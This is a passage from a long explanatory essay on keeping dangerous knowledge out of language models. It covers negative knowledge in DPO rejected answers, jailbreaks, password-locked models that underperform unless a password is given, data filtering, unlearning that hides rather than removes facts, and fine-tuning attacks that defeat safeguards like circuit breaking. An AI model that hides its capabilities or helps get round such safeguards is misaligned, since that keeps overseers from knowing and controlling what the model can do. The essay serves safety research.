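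He sketches a simple circuit to explain how another context could use this record. One part retrieves the next token of a memorised password, and another supplies a sign, which is negative after "regular" and positive after "reverse". The network multiplies the two and adds the result to the token's score. If every memorised password passes through the same multiplication, training the network to reverse the sign for the useful-negative passwords also reverses it for the held-out ones.

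The experiment fell far short of a complete reversal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that all 26 tokens start with equal weight and that, after "regular", the circuit divides the weight of the password's next token by 150. That token's probability falls to about 1 in 3,750. A complete reversal after "reverse" would multiply the weight by 150 and raise the probability to 86%. The 13% relative increase requires multiplying the weight by only 1.14.

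In the comments on the forum post, Roger said he wouldn't bet on anything as precise as this circuit, because it generalises perfectly and the real network clearly doesn't. He suggested that the small increase might be leakage into neighbouring dimensions of the network's internal space. Another reader pointed to a paper on out-of-context meta-learning, in which researchers trained models on documents and on tasks that required information from some of them. The models also learned to use information from the other documents. Roger agreed that the technique was the same and thought the paper had probably influenced him. His experiment shows that this kind of generalisation can also extend to examples the model learned only to avoid.

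The ideal solution under a KL penalty wouldn't produce any of this, because it sets the probabilities for each prompt separately. A low reward after "regular" doesn't affect the ideal probabilities after "reverse". Nothing in training rewards or penalises the held-out passwords after "reverse", so the ideal model would leave them at chance. But the third phase used ordinary prediction there, and a perfect learner would divide all the probability among the 2,432 useful-negative passwords, leaving the held-out ones with none and therefore below chance. They can rise above chance only because the two contexts share weights, and the increase may have been temporary because further training moved the network closer to the perfect fit.

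Even the ideal solution permits another kind of leak, because it makes a penalised password less likely than a comparable random one. Roger notes that a user who can see the model's probabilities could extract sensitive information by looking for abnormally low ones. A developer can withhold those probabilities by keeping the model closed, but not after publishing its weights.

### Why jailbreaks and the Waluigi effect are different

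Roger argues that ordinary jailbreaks don't draw on negative knowledge. His argument depends on models having been able to write the harmful content before safety training, and he cites the GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 technical report as evidence that they could.

In the experiment, the "reverse" prefix brought out held-out passwords only after the third phase had trained the model to respond to it with other negative passwords. Someone who can only send prompts can't add such a training phase, but the developer might add one by accident. In Roger's example, low-reward text contains correct functions found nowhere else in the training data. Later training to write correct code would then reward the model for using what it had learned from negative examples.

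His argument covers typical jailbreaks but allows for exceptions. If chemists write the rejected answers for safety training, those answers may include details the pretrained model didn't know, and a later jailbreak could in principle elicit them. A developer could check by trying hard to get the same details from the model from before safety training. If that model can produce them, the jailbreak has only overcome a low prior. If it can't, and the details appear in the rejected answers, negative knowledge is the more likely explanation.

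Roger also gives three reasons why his result isn't evidence for the Waluigi effect, a hypothesis about rule-breaking. First, the hypothesis concerns behaviour learned in pretraining, whereas his passwords occur only in negative examples. Second, he studied a worst-case toy setting and made no claim about what happens in practice. Third, he provided quantitative evidence for the effect he was studying. The first reason is the most important, since the other two concern the scope and quality of the evidence.

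A reader of the post suggested that negative reinforcement teaches a model "these are the things to avoid saying", which could make the whole cluster easier to elicit. The experiment gives this some support, since a single prefix did make a group of forbidden strings slightly more likely together. But Roger had explicitly trained the reversal on 95% of that group. Evidence of the Waluigi effect would have to show that forbidding the passwords made them easier to elicit than they would otherwise have been, and Roger made no such comparison.

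### Whether reinforcement learning memorises as much as DPO

Roger used DPO because a model would take much longer to memorise the passwords through RLHF. He expected long RLHF runs to give the same results, since DPO implicitly optimises the same objective. But two methods with the same optimum can still leave different information in the weights.

Reinforcement learning usually scores answers that the model generates itself. After the first phase, a generated password had about a 1 in 1.7 × 10¹⁹ chance of being one of the 2,560 negative passwords, so training would practically never have had one to penalise, and developers would have to insert them by hand. This problem doesn't arise in Roger's example of an AI system that finds a bug in its developers' code, because the model writes the exploit itself.

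Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared the two routes in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They counted an example as memorised if the model could complete it almost word for word and a control model that had never trained on it couldn't. When they trained models directly on preferences with Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO, the models memorised 18.2% to 19.5% of one set of code examples. When they used the same examples only to train a reward model, the language model trained on its scores memorised 0.9%.

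The likely reason is that a score carries very little information. In one run with a weak KL penalty, the language model ended up writing only "#", the character that starts a comment in Python. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to give comments high scores. The language model had learned a crude preference from those scores, but not the text of any example.

Pappu and colleagues used different models for the two routes, which weakens the comparison. They also measured memorisation only of preferred answers, and memorisation of rejected answers might differ. Direct preference training memorised only 0.6% of a second set, in which the targets were invented file paths containing personal names, so its rate isn't always high. Even so, the results are a good reason to doubt that longer RLHF training alone would have reproduced Roger's effect. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024)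 supports this doubt with a theoretical argument that DPO overfits its preference data more than PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that many developers have used for RLHF.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, are less reassuring about reinforcement learning. They report that open models readily reproduce post-training data, including questions used in reinforcement learning. They searched for matches in meaning as well as wording. In one example, a model generated a mathematics question that differed from a training question mainly in its wrong answer options. The string similarity between the two questions was 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorisation, but their similarity in meaning was 0.986. They estimate that string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the data they could extract.

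The low rates that Pappu and colleagues found come from a test that counts only near-exact copies. String matching works for passwords, because only an exact copy of a password is dangerous. But a paraphrase of a dangerous technique may be as useful as the original, so the test could miss most of the risk. Barbero and colleagues weren't looking for rejected answers either, so their results don't show that a model repeats what it learned to avoid.

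### Text with a warning attached

A developer can also mark text as bad without giving it a low reward, by adding a label and training the model to predict the whole document. This training makes everything in the document more likely, at least after similar text. Roger mentions a related method that trains a model on examples that begin with their desired reward. He says leaks of information from examples labelled as bad would be unsurprising, since the model only has to give too little weight to the label, whereas the effect he studies requires a model capable enough to generalise from the prefix.

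Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested the labelling approach on Llama 3.2 3B. He fine-tuned each copy of the model on clean code mixed with one other kind of material, then asked it for programs that could contain security flaws. Before fine-tuning, 16.7% of the programs were vulnerable. Training on vulnerable code with no warning raised this to 83.3%, and training on the same kind of code with labels such as "DO NOT USE" raised it to 76.7%. Training on prose descriptions of the flaws, with no code in them, raised it to 33.3%.

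The first two fine-tuned models had similar rates, but the comparison is imprecise. All the rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 test prompts per condition. If so, the warning made a difference of two programs, and the test could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points. Every program from the model trained with warnings also included the warning text, so the model had learned to write bad code with a warning attached, as in its training data.

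The more important qualification is that Llama could already write vulnerable code before the experiment. Fine-tuning made such code four or five times as common, so it seems to have changed the model's prior rather than taught it new content. The experiment does show that a warning label is no substitute for negative reinforcement. A label presumably wouldn't stop a model from learning a new fact either, but the experiment didn't test that.

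Enkhbayar attributes the result to overlap inside the network. In a different model, Gemma 2 2B, an internal feature associated with running code activated at 150 to 180 on vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and below 20 on secure code. He concludes that the model fails to separate describing a flaw from producing it. That goes too far, because a feature that responds to vulnerable code should be active whether or not a warning accompanies it. The network might represent the warning elsewhere.

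Wrong answers can also improve a model without teaching it any facts. Hamdan and Yuret trained one copy of Mistral 7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers, then chose the option that the first copy favoured most strongly relative to the second. This raised accuracy from 66.3% for the first copy alone to 81.2%. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points. When unrelated sentences replaced the wrong answers, accuracy was still about 70%.

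Such sentences can't have taught the model science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and the negative examples brought it out. Their second copy learned to make wrong answers more likely, so this isn't negative reinforcement in the strict sense. But the result shows that an experiment on negative knowledge needs something like random passwords, because with real facts, training on negative examples may only bring out what the model already knew.

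### Likelihood displacement

Negative examples can also make a model produce unwanted text that the examples never contained. DPO can make preferred answers less likely, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, each answer is a single token. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" in reply to one prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

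To explain this, they use the vector W that the network assigns to each token in its output layer. A token's score is the product of its vector and the network's internal state. Training moves that state in the direction W₊ − W₋, from the rejected token towards the preferred one. Under simplifying assumptions, the log-probability of any other token z then changes at a rate proportional to

$$W_z\cdot(W_+ - W_-),$$

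apart from a term that is the same for all such tokens.

Suppose each word's vector has two coordinates, one for how negative the word is and one for how emphatic. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1), "Nope" is (1, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Moving from "Never" to "No" gives the direction (−1, −1). "Yes" scores 2 in that direction and "Nope" scores −1, so "Yes" gains on "Nope", even though the preferred answer, "No", was negative. "No" tends to lose probability too, because its vector is so similar to the one for "Never".

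The same thing happened in the experiment where DPO training to refuse unsafe requests made chat models refuse less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and marked one as preferred. The models were already fairly safe, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another moved probability towards compliance, and the refusal rate of Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Pairs of two harmful answers had the same effect. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers prevented the drop. Refusal rates rose further when the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most, by a measure based on the network's internal states.

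Neither experiment involves negative knowledge, because OLMo already knew the word "Yes" and the chat models already knew how to comply with the requests. The rejected answers came from the models themselves, so they contained little that the models couldn't already write. Like a jailbreak, likelihood displacement makes a model more likely to show an ability it already has, but the developer causes it by accident and it affects every user. Roger's passwords, by contrast, became more likely because the model had stored those exact strings from the rejected answers.

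### What to put in negative examples

Roger recommends that AI developers either limit the amount of sensitive information in training data, even if it always comes with the lowest reward, or show that the effect he describes is very unlikely to apply.

This advice is very easy to follow for secrets. Developers can use invented passwords, access keys and personal records to train a model to refuse to reveal real ones. An unpatched security flaw is harder, because the developer may want to suppress that exact exploit. Developers could still use invented flaws of the same kind to train the model not to exploit bugs in general, and repairing the real flaw would remove the need to train the model against that exploit.

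Using harmful instructions as rejected answers takes more judgement. If the model wrote the answer itself, training against it exposes the model to little new information. An answer from an expert or a stronger model may contain information the model lacks, so the case for removing the crucial details is much stronger.

Removing all the harmful text would create other problems. Hamdan and Yuret found that plausible wrong answers helped much more than irrelevant ones, and Razin and colleagues found that training backfires when the two answers in a pair are too similar. If an editor cuts a harmful answer until it reads like a refusal, training on the pair may do more harm than good. It would probably be better if the rejected answer openly complied with the request but gave vague or false details in place of the dangerous ones. A model should be able to learn to refuse immediately from such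 examples, since an immediate refusal comes before any details. Training it to stop partway through a harmful answer may require more realistic text, and a developer would have to test whether the sanitised version works.

How much a model memorises also depends on the stage of training. In experiments by Pappu and colleagues, models memorised 17.6% of the code examples they trained on directly, and in a separate test, between 43% and 47% of memorised examples survived later reinforcement learning. The models almost never memorised examples that only the reward model had seen. If a developer needs accurate dangerous text, showing it to a reward model or another separate classifier is therefore safer than showing it to the language model that users will talk to.

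A developer can also measure the leak by planting unique, harmless strings, called canaries, in the data. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) does this with DPO, measuring the probability the trained model assigns to the rest of a canary given its beginning. To test for negative knowledge, the developer would put canaries only in the rejected answers. An unusually low probability in the original context would show that the model had stored them, and an unusually high one in another context would reproduce Roger's effect in a real training run.

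## Models that lack the content: filtered training data and unlearning

The surest way to keep a language model from storing a dangerous text is never to train on it, either as an example to follow or as one to avoid. Developers can filter such text out of the pretraining data, or try to remove knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. Either way, they have to check that the knowledge is absent. A model's failure to produce it is weak evidence, because a model that has the knowledge but suppresses it also doesn't produce it.

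### Capabilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count, so a tester may ask a model to translate French words like a professional but may not include a French dictionary. A tester can prove that a model possesses a capability by finding one prompt that works, but can't prove that the model lacks it however many prompts fail, because an untried prompt might work.

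The researchers hid capabilities in models to find out how well testers could uncover them. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually the small open model Pythia-1B. The tasks locked in this way were writing code, explaining errors in code, mathematics and multiple-choice exam questions.

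Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability.

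The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model provided the demonstrations, the locked model outperformed it but often stayed well below its own performance with the password. A tester who can't demonstrate expert work could therefore underestimate what a model knows.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, not demonstrations. It recovered most of the locked model's performance in programming and code criticism but did much worse in mathematics. Without the password, the model solved so few mathematics problems that there were almost no correct answers to reward. When the researchers locked a model so that it produced random tokens, there were no useful outputs to reinforce.

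Capabilities that training hides by accident may be harder to reach than those locked behind a password, which is a simple condition. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't make their models resistant to jailbreaks, so the experiments show how well fine-tuning works as a test for hidden capabilities but not how often prompting would fail to reveal them.

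Later tests support this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review several in *Deep Ignorance* and conclude that fine-tuning on a few examples is especially effective at bringing out latent capabilities. The best methods for resisting it had withstood only dozens or hundreds of examples. A model that resisted far more fine-tuning would therefore be much more likely to really lack the knowledge.

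### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce such a model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied what the training data contained about biology relevant to weapons. They used a public test, WMDP-Bio, and its accompanying scientific documents as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document that contained at least two key terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. In the second, a small classifier judged whether each flagged document was really about those topics. The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. This cut 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase, many of them presumably harmless. Even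 the two-stage version used less than 1% of the computation that training required.

On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers trained their models only until they could reach about 50%, so the ordinary score would have revealed little. They therefore used two stricter versions. In one, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

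When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the stricter multiple-choice test, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal activations on harmful text. Filtering did not appear to lower overall performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension outside biology.

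When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to virology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Those articles can hardly have taught a model virology, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept that knowledge.

They then fine-tuned the models on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. In a forum summary, O'Brien says that performance can improve but stays well below the unfiltered model's. According to the paper, the models' resistance to this fine-tuning is more than ten times that of earlier post-training safeguards.

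The researchers concede that 10,000 steps isn't much, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting good training data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP tests and documents, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go beyond filtering by adding documents with false biology to the last phase of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to overwrite than ignorance. They found no convincing improvement over filtering, and the false documents often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that the documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

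Filtering also prevents some kinds of harmful behaviour better than the rest. Other researchers had filtered toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which require no special knowledge. Any fluent model can write an insult, so developers can't remove that ability by filtering out a few million documents.

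### What AI companies filter, and newer results

AI companies disclose little about their filtering. The most concrete account is from Anthropic, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering reduced the model's advantage over random guessing by 33%, with no loss of useful abilities. If guessing gives 25%, for instance, accuracy might fall from 34% to 31%. The model had known little to begin with and kept most of it, so filtering reduced its knowledge without eliminating it.

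OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), says the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could do what her team had done, but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do. *Deep Ignorance* likewise complains that no developer had explained precisely what it filtered, how much, or how well the filter worked.

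Other developers have not yet tailored detection to individual harms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from pretraining text and leaves tailored detection for future work.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a more precise filter on a harmless subject, medicine. They replaced individual words and phrases with a placeholder, kept the rest of each document, and never trained the model to predict what they had removed. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, then performed on medical text as if they had been trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but did not score noticeably worse in other sciences and the humanities.

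Models can apparently learn to refuse questions about a subject they know very little about. After refusal training, models trained on data with medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. Rathi and Radford think learning to refuse is easy for these models because they only have to distinguish text they have trained on from text they haven't. Models trained on data with whole documents removed did much worse and refused many ordinary requests too.

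Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents the filter missed or from a few examples in its prompt.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Unlearning does not require training a new model. Some methods change the model's weights, while others intervene only while it runs, for example by editing its activations. Intervening at run time preserves general ability, but according to *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, it may suppress the output while leaving the underlying representation intact.

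Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether changing the weights does better. They start with a strict definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had learned the fact would have slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if, apart from random variation in training, the weights afterwards would have been the same in both cases. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning process, the condition is

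$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They applied unlearning to a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the others. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one, so any accuracy that returned on the facts left out of retraining had to come from information still in the weights. Ordinary relearning tests can't distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge.

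The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of historical events, exam questions and a cleaned version of WMDP. Of the three unlearning methods tested, one directly lowered the probability of the facts, one trained the model on wrong answers, and the third, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disrupted the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject. For every method that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining.

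Guessing on a four-option test gives 25%, so the 88% recovery figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived. If the original model scored 80%, recovering 88% of that score would mean scoring about 70%, which keeps 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Deeb and Roger also ran a control with random birth years for invented people. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on some after training on the rest, which confirms that knowing some of the birth years barely helps in guessing the others. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on the birth years and then applied unlearning, retraining recovered less than 35% with two of the three methods, not far from guessing. Knowledge from fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, although they tried only one such dataset. If that holds more widely, developers might find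 it easier to remove what a model learned from rejected answers in safety training than what it learned from the web.

High recovery is strong evidence that unlearning only hid the facts. Low recovery is weaker evidence that it removed them, because unlearning might have hidden each fact separately, so that uncovering some wouldn't uncover the rest. The test also works only for isolated facts, because a skill such as programming is hard to divide into pieces that reveal nothing about one another.

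For a skill, a better comparison is with a model that never learned it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, made this comparison in chess. They trained models on game records but withheld the training signal for every reply to a check, where the player must end an attack on their king. They also trained models normally and then removed the skill by unlearning.

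Models unlearned by directly lowering the probability of the right replies to a check regained most of the skill within 12 steps of further training on chess positions without a check. They then gave 81% to 91% of the relevant probability to legal replies rather than to moves that left the king under attack. In models that had never learned the skill, the same training changed this share by less than 3 percentage points. When the researchers restored the withheld examples, these models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as models that had once had it.

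### Suppression during pretraining

The best recent result comes from moving unlearning into pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a corpus and pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made some of the removed documents less likely. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives that number as a multiple of the number needed after filtering whole documents alone.

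| Parameters | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering individual words | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.5 | 2.2 | 20.4 |

Unlearning after pretraining added little to filtering at any model size, while the benefit of suppression during pretraining grew quickly with size. Suppression reduced performance only slightly on general text, but more on biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted the models to retain.

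The protection is much less impressive in absolute terms. At the largest size, the model that needed 20 times as much fine-tuning still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pretraining total. By the end of longer attacks, its results on medical questions were no better protected than those of a model with individual words filtered out of its training data.

Filtering alone lasted just 100,000 tokens here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind after 305 million. Differences between the models explain some of this gap, but the choice of measure probably explains more. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes very little text, but it has to learn particular findings to answer questions about them. Developers worried about specific techniques should therefore give more weight to tests of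 specific knowledge.

Suppression also brings back the problem of negative knowledge, since the model now trains on the removed documents as text to avoid. Glarou and Jaggi found evidence that the subject as a whole isn't easy to recover, but they didn't test whether details from the suppressed documents could appear in another context, as Roger's passwords did.

### What a prompt has to supply

A jailbreak can make a model more likely to use a capability it already has, but that isn't enough when the model lacks the content. If neither the weights nor the prompt contains any information about a fact, the model can only guess.

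Each of Roger's passwords takes about 75 bits of information to specify. A model that never stored a password can reproduce it only if the prompt contains those 75 bits, in which case the user already has the password.

A jailbroken model that lacks the harmful content may comply but write nonsense. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, wrote that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. Counting every on-topic reply as a successful jailbreak, as Wei and colleagues did, would seriously overstate the danger from filtered models.

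O'Brien and colleagues tried two kinds of adversarial prompt on their models, one with 16 worked examples and one produced by an automated search. The filtered models resisted both well when the answer options were hidden. In the multiple-choice format, the worked examples were more effective, and circuit breaking resisted them better than filtering did. Attacks on the models' internal activations worked surprisingly well when the options were visible but not when they were hidden. The researchers suspect that these attacks brought out general skill at multiple-choice tests, which filtering had not removed.

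Filtered models can still use the missing content when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking impaired the models' ability to use the abstract, so it complements filtering. No safeguard or combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt.

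How much this helps a malicious user depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues remark that if a search tool can find the information, the user could have searched for it directly. That is fair for a fact in an abstract, and they deliberately wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. It is less reassuring when the information is spread across specialist papers that the user can't follow. A model that can read, combine and explain those papers adds a great deal, even if it knew none of their contents beforehand. The experiment didn't test that kind of help.

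### Whether a model can work out what is missing

The prompt doesn't have to supply all the missing content if the model can derive the rest. A model can't derive arbitrary facts such as passwords and birthdays from other knowledge, but it may be able to derive a technique from the general chemistry or biology that developers want it to keep.

Models sometimes learn more than their training data seems to contain. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents with occasional snippets of French, and that researchers could still elicit basic French from it. The filter had missed those snippets, so the case shows that a model may need very little material to learn from, but not that it can learn without any.

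Marosi and Antal's chess models are a cleaner test, because some were trained only on games in which no check occurred. Faced with the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move the player chose above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for models with normal training. Choosing well among legal replies mostly takes a general sense of good moves, so these similar scores overstate how much of the missing skill the models recovered. In a related experiment, a model not trained on replies to check gave about half its probability to moves that left the king in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

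A harder test used pairs of positions in which only one of two moves was legal on the first board and only the other was legal on the second. The models that had never seen a check ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest. Fully trained models scored 93% to 97%, and a model that ignored the board would have scored zero. The models that had never seen a check had therefore learned much of the rule, probably from related positions, since players also avoid moves that would expose a king not yet in check. Withholding the training signal for those positions greatly reduced how much of the rule the models could infer.

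By contrast, a model trained on a written code for molecules, but not on the digit that marks the closing of a ring of atoms, gave the correct digit a probability of only 0.0004. Every chess game shows reasons to protect the king, whereas the notation for a ring is a convention. Dangerous knowledge presumably includes both principles that a model could infer and measurements or tricks that it couldn't.

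Marosi and Antal also derived a formula for how much a leaky filter gives away. Let f be the share of the relevant examples that stays in training. Comparing models that predict all other text equally well, they found that the odds of a legal reply in chess were

$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot \text{odds}(0),$$

where odds(1) belongs to a model with all the examples and odds(0) to a model with none. Suppose the first is 100 to 1 and the second 1.5 to 1, which is close to the ratio they measured in their better chess models. The model with no examples then gives a legal reply 60% of its probability. If the filter misses 3% of the examples, the odds rise to about 4.5 to 1, or 82%. In this case the leak contributes twice as much as everything the model could infer. In weaker models, inference counted for relatively more. With no adjustment, the formula also worked for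 a 7-billion-parameter model learning the capitals of countries, but it was well off for several other skills.

The same experiments explain why filtering can look both more and less effective as models grow. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as both improved, as Rathi and Radford had found, but filtered models also needed less data to close it. The better chess models acquired the missing rule with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3% to 8% including a warm-up on other positions. A scrambled version of the rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the true one, so the models were specifically prepared for the true rule. This preparation hardly showed in their earlier scores. Among models that scored near the bottom, the score predicted which of two would learn the skill with less data only 53% of the time, little better than chance.

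So even a model that truly lacks a skill may be close to having it, and we can't tell how close from a low test score. But Marosi and Antal used further training, not prompts, to produce the skill. Their work doesn't establish whether a few examples or a long explanation in a prompt would do the same, which is the most important question for jailbreaks.

Results for factual knowledge are mixed. In *Under the Influence* (2026), researchers removed the text that supported certain facts and retrained their models. Accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points. The models may have inferred the facts from other text, but the filter may also have missed some of the sources. Even without filtering, the models scored poorly on the full set of facts, so accuracy may have had little room to fall.

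Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model after filtering documents about the programming language Rust down to 3% of their usual share of the data. Its Rust programs compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered data. With a little Rust and plenty of text about other programming languages still in its training data, the model could write some Rust that compiled.

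None of these experiments shows what the strongest models of 2026 could derive. The largest models tested have about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers tested trained responses or short answers, not long reasoning with tools. Strong models might work out much more, since a model that can reason through an unfamiliar problem doesn't need to have read the solution. They might also get stuck on details that only an experiment can supply. To find out, a developer would have to train two frontier models on the same data, except with a harmless subject filtered out for one of them. Both would then need time to reason about that subject, on some questions whose answers follow from the remaining text and some whose answers don't. Companies have the means to do this, but no such comparison is public.

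In an article on GRAM, an early method for controlling access to dual-use capabilities, Anthropic acknowledges that some of these capabilities may be "so entangled with general knowledge" that neither filtering nor a method like GRAM can separate them cleanly. Anthropic hasn't applied GRAM to any Claude model.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would remain useful even if strong models could derive the missing content. A model that has to derive an answer must reason at length, which gives a classifier monitoring the model far more text in which to detect the attempt.

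## Protecting a model that keeps the capability

Filtering training data has so far removed only part of what models know about dangerous subjects, and unlearning mostly hides that knowledge, so developers usually have to assume that a capable model still has some harmful abilities. They can train the model to refuse in more situations, put separate classifiers around it, or limit who may use it. Refusal training lowers the probability of a harmful answer, while classifiers and access limits don't change that probability but are meant to keep the answer from reaching the wrong person.

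### From a probability to a number of harmful answers

In the worked example of a KL penalty, a harmful answer still had a probability of about 1 in 88,000 after training. Anyone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal. But a million similar requests would produce about 11 harmful answers, and a user who repeated the request 61,000 times would have an even chance of getting at least one.

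This average puts no limit on what a jailbreak can do, because it weights each context by how often it comes up in ordinary use, while an attacker looks for the contexts in which the model is weakest. Suppose that one request in a million contains a prompt that makes the harmful answer 50% likely. That prompt adds only half a harmful answer to the expected 11, so a developer who watches only the overall rate would hardly notice it. But the person who wrote the prompt can keep sending it and will get a harmful answer about half the time.

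### Forecasting rare behaviours

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users may then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how badly a model would behave on the worst prompt in a much larger set.

They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the share of the model's possible replies to it that show the unwanted behaviour. A tester who draws one reply per prompt may see nothing but refusals. The elicitation probabilities still distinguish a prompt that works once in a thousand attempts from one that works once in a billion. The researchers convert each probability p into a score,

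$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as p rises. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that the highest score among n prompts often grows in a straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues fit such a line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extend it.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

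To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write many requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that four models, two of them base models, would reply with one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

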